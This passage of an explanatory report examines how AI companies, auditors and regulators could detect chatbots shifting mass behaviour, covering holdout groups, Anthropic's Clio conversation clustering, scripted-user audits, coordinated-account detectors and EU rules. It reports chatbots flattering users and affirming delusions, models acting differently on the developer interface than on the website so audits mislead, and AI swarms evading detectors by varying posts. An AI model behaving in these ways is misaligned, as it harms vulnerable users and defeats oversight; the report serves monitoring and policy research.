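The largest companies could easily do what the second row requires. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, a holdout group of one in a thousand would contain 800,000 people.

A staggered release works in a similar way. The company gives the update to different groups on different days, in random order. If the update changes behaviour, the change should appear in each group soon after that group gets it, whereas a news story would affect every group on the same day. OpenAI gave its March 2025 update of GPT-4o to subscribers before free users, but the two groups differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison. A staggered release also stops being useful for comparison once everyone has the update.

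To detect synchronized behaviour, the company would have to compare the model's users with the holdout group day by day as well as on average. A model could bunch withdrawals onto the same days without changing their average number, so the daily count would vary more among its users than in the holdout group. This might happen only during a bank scare or an election, so the company would probably miss it if it disbanded the holdout group after a month.

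The greatest practical difficulty is that AI companies seldom see what their users do offline. When OpenAI tested the sycophantic update in April 2025, it measured ratings and usage, which don't show whether anyone quit a job or moved their savings. The company could ask users, but self-reports can mislead, as clicks on Facebook's "I Voted" button did. Facebook's researchers could check those clicks against public voting records, but bank and medical records are private, and matching them to chatbot accounts would put what people confided and what they then did in the same database. A trusted third party could do the matching and release only group totals, which would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it.

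Contagion can also spread the effect to the holdout group. Suppose a new model raises withdrawals by 0.1 percentage points among its users, and their talk then raises everyone's by another 0.5 points. If the rate started at 1%, it would rise to 1.6% among users of the new model and 1.5% in the holdout group. The company would measure an effect of 0.1 points when the real one was 0.6. Assigning whole cities instead of individuals would capture more of the spread, but the estimate would be less precise because there are far fewer cities than users.

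A holdout group also measures only the difference between two versions of a model. If the old and new versions both advised worried customers to withdraw their money, the two groups would behave alike, even if the advice was causing a bank run.

### Grouping conversations by theme

AI companies can also look for sudden changes in the conversations themselves. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with Claude without having staff read them. It works in five steps:

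1. A model notes certain features of each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done.
2. Clio converts each of these short descriptions into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary, leaving out private details.
4. Clio sorts the thousands of groups into broader categories.
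5. Analysts explore the results on a map, where they can colour the groups by features such as size or growth rate.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to do this every day.

Suppose 20 conversations in a typical day's sample of 100,000 ask whether a certain bank is safe, and one morning 2,000 do. On the map, a tiny group would have grown a hundredfold overnight. But this would show only that many users had the same worry, which a news story could explain. To find out whether the chatbot was encouraging withdrawals, the company would also have to record what it recommended. If 20% of its answers recommended withdrawing money before an update and 85% did afterwards, while the news stayed the same, the update would be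 the likely cause of the increase.

Clio has already found groups of accounts working together. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them. Because Clio compares meanings, it also caught schemes whose wording varied too much for a simple text search to find. These cases involved people misusing Claude, not separate users whom Claude had influenced in the same way.

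Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't show what people do after a conversation or prove that a pattern is absent. Clio is also poor at finding rare themes. If one conversation in 190,000 were about an awakened AI, a sample of 100,000 would probably contain one or none.

Some of Clio's privacy protections would make synchronized behaviour harder to spot. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and its privacy filters can hide discussions of some organisations and public figures. An analyst might therefore miss a panic about a particular bank. Clio also doesn't support analysis by location, so it would be hard to notice that Claude was giving one county the wrong election date. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate misuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

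Monitoring of this kind therefore works best with weaker privacy protections. When Tamkin and colleagues audited an analysis of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups, but they could not offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from Clio's results. It explains that part of the protection comes from a model that can make mistakes when it grades each summary's privacy from 1 to 5.

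Monitoring also creates a free-speech problem, because a system that can find a growing panic can also find people planning a lawful protest. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to look for unforeseen risks. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its policies banned. Anthropic restricts who can see Clio's results, but a government might demand access or require a company to build a more intrusive system.

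Only the company that runs a chatbot can do this kind of analysis. Outside researchers depend on people who donate their conversations, such as the 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied. That sample is far too small to detect a theme spreading through millions of users.

### Testing chatbots with scripted users

Researchers who can't see other people's conversations with a chatbot can run test conversations of their own. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had the AI model Kimi K2 play a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. They used 14 opening messages to test GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through the developer interface, which most researchers use because it is easy to automate. This produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. On the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand.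 Two people graded each of ChatGPT's replies for behaviours such as flattering the user, treating a delusion as true or suggesting outside help.

The same model could behave very differently on the website and through the developer interface. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as on the website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the interface. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, with more harmful behaviour on the website. Even so, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour there as GPT-5. When the researchers retested one of the developer versions two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. An audit can therefore be wrong about the chatbot people use, or go out of date without anyone outside the company knowing.

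With only 14 conversations per version, the study can't estimate small differences reliably. The two graders agreed only moderately about individual behaviours, with a correlation of 0.41, but the main results held with either grader. The website conversations used ChatGPT's temporary mode to stop one from affecting the next, so they didn't cover users whose history shapes the answers.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real messages instead of invented ones, drawn from 589 conversation histories of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. For each user message, they gave a model the preceding conversation, up to 20 messages in all, and recorded its reply. They then restored the original conversation before moving on to the user's next message, so the model's reply could not change what followed.

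Every model produced fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than the chatbots had in the original conversations. This was true even of GPT-4o, which had produced most of those conversations. The researchers had chosen conversations that went badly, so a second attempt would tend to look better even if the model had not changed. The original chatbots may also have had memories of earlier chats or special instructions that the test left out. Moore and colleagues therefore warn that their results may understate the problem in some real chatbots. For GPT-5.4, a longer history was associated with more delusional replies and fewer attempts to discourage violence, which suggests that short tests can be misleading. OpenAI, Google and public funders helped to fund *DelusionEval*.

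A similar audit could look for synchronized behaviour, which neither study did. Every morning, scripted users with different backgrounds could ask the main chatbots whether a certain bank is safe, or which party to vote for, and researchers could track the share of answers that recommend each action. By the same formula as before, detecting a rise from 5% to 20% in the share of answers that recommend withdrawing takes only about 80 conversations before the change and 80 after it. Changes in advice are far easier to detect than changes in behaviour because they can be much sharper.

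Universities, journalists and regulators could run such audits, as the Dutch data protection authority did before the 2025 election. Because the users are scripted, the audits don't put anyone's privacy at risk. But auditors learn only how a model answers the questions they think to ask, and nobody would have thought to ask GPT-4o about spirals before March 2025. Auditors also can't see how many real people ask a question or follow the advice.

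### Finding accounts that act together

Social media platforms look for fake accounts by searching for activity too similar to be independent. Suppose two accounts each post 10 links in a week, chosen at random from 10,000. The chance that they share five or more is less than one in ten trillion. Real people don't choose at random, since thousands of them may post the same popular article, so a good detector gives more weight to rare links and unusual timing. It then connects the suspicious pairs and looks for groups in which most accounts are connected to one another.

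An AI swarm could evade this monitoring by having its accounts post different things at different times. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the patterns of real grassroots movements. They recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms. Their aim is to make manipulation harder and more expensive, since nobody can prevent it completely.

Genuine movements can also look like swarms, because people who are angry about the same event may post the same slogans and links within minutes. In the campaign to save GPT-4o, thousands of accounts used one hashtag, and some supporters had AI write their messages. A detector might easily have misclassified the campaign as a swarm.

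Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if swarms are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 bursts of posting come from swarms, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine bursts. It would flag 90 swarms and 999 genuine bursts, so only about one alarm in 12 would be correct. If the platform removed every flagged account, it would mostly silence real people, often just as they were trying to organise.

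Schroeder and colleagues try to limit the threat to free speech by having platforms judge whether accounts are authentic and independent, rather than whether their posts are true. Users could also choose to label or hide posts that probably come from swarms, so platforms would not have to delete them. The researchers are wary of making everyone prove their identity. This would deter bots, but it could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who depend on anonymity, and millions of people have no identity documents. A government could also misuse its power over detection to punish platforms it dislikes.

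Platforms have the best data for monitoring, but they may lack the motivation, because fake accounts can increase the activity that earns them advertising money. Each company also sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI observed in February 2026 that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-profit groups and international bodies that would combine evidence from many places and publish verified reports of incidents. It would not punish anyone, but regulators could act on its reports.

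The proposal targets fake accounts. A company that gave millions of users the same bad advice in private would create no suspicious network of accounts for the observatory to find. To detect this, the observatory would also need regular chatbot audits and counts from organisations such as banks, which could be hard to get.

### What laws and company policies require

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. The company removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that other policies would cover it, including restrictions on political campaigning and investigations into misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue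 for society and regulators.

In May 2026, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's safety practices fit with new laws in California and the European Union. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the framework's treatment of persuasion may change again.

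Google DeepMind (2026) has added an "exploratory" warning level for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Its tests build on experiments that compare people who talk to an AI with people who don't, and measure what they do as well as what they think. These experiments provide better evidence than tests of the model alone, but they measure effects on separate volunteers, not on a population. At the time of the 2024 elections, Anthropic's usage policy banned political campaigning and election interference. Such a ban restricts what customers may do with Claude but doesn't measure Claude's own influence.

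All three companies have signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, which had 29 signatories in February 2026, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but once a company has signed, the European Commission focuses its enforcement of the AI Act on whether that company follows the code.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. It defines this as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or important decision-makers. Covert campaigns clearly fit this definition, but giving millions of people the same honest advice probably doesn't, because nobody is strategically distorting anything. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to economic security and democratic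 processes, so a company could decide to assess the risk of an accidental bank run.

The code does not quite require companies to measure effects on populations. Signatories must keep gathering information about a model after its release, but this can concern its "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The "and/or" lets a company study its model's capabilities without ever measuring its effects on people. The code lists privacy-protecting analysis of usage logs, social media monitoring and work with outside researchers only as examples of how to gather this information. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the EU's AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could support this monitoring, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

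The code should help outside auditors. It requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and it forbids retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules. However, companies may provide this access through a developer interface, and Kirgis and colleagues found that models can behave very differently there than in the chatbots people use.

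Signatories must also report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health or property, if they establish or reasonably suspect that their model caused them. They generally have 15 days to report such harm. But a company with no holdout group and no record of what its chatbot recommended would have little reason to suspect that it had contributed to a bank run, so it might not have to report it.

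Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulation, whether or not a company has signed the code. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. The article bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they also seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A chatbot that gave thousands of startups sound advice to leave a failing bank would break neither rule, even if it greatly sped up the run.

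The European Commission began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). The AI Office oversees chatbots whose provider also makes the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and national authorities oversee most others. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose hidden persuasion, because users who don't know that a chatbot is manipulating them have no reason to complain.

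Article 5 bans certain effects without requiring anyone to measure them. To prove that a chatbot had led many people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, a regulator would need to know what similar people did without the chatbot. A randomly chosen holdout group would provide that comparison, but the company would have to set one up in advance.
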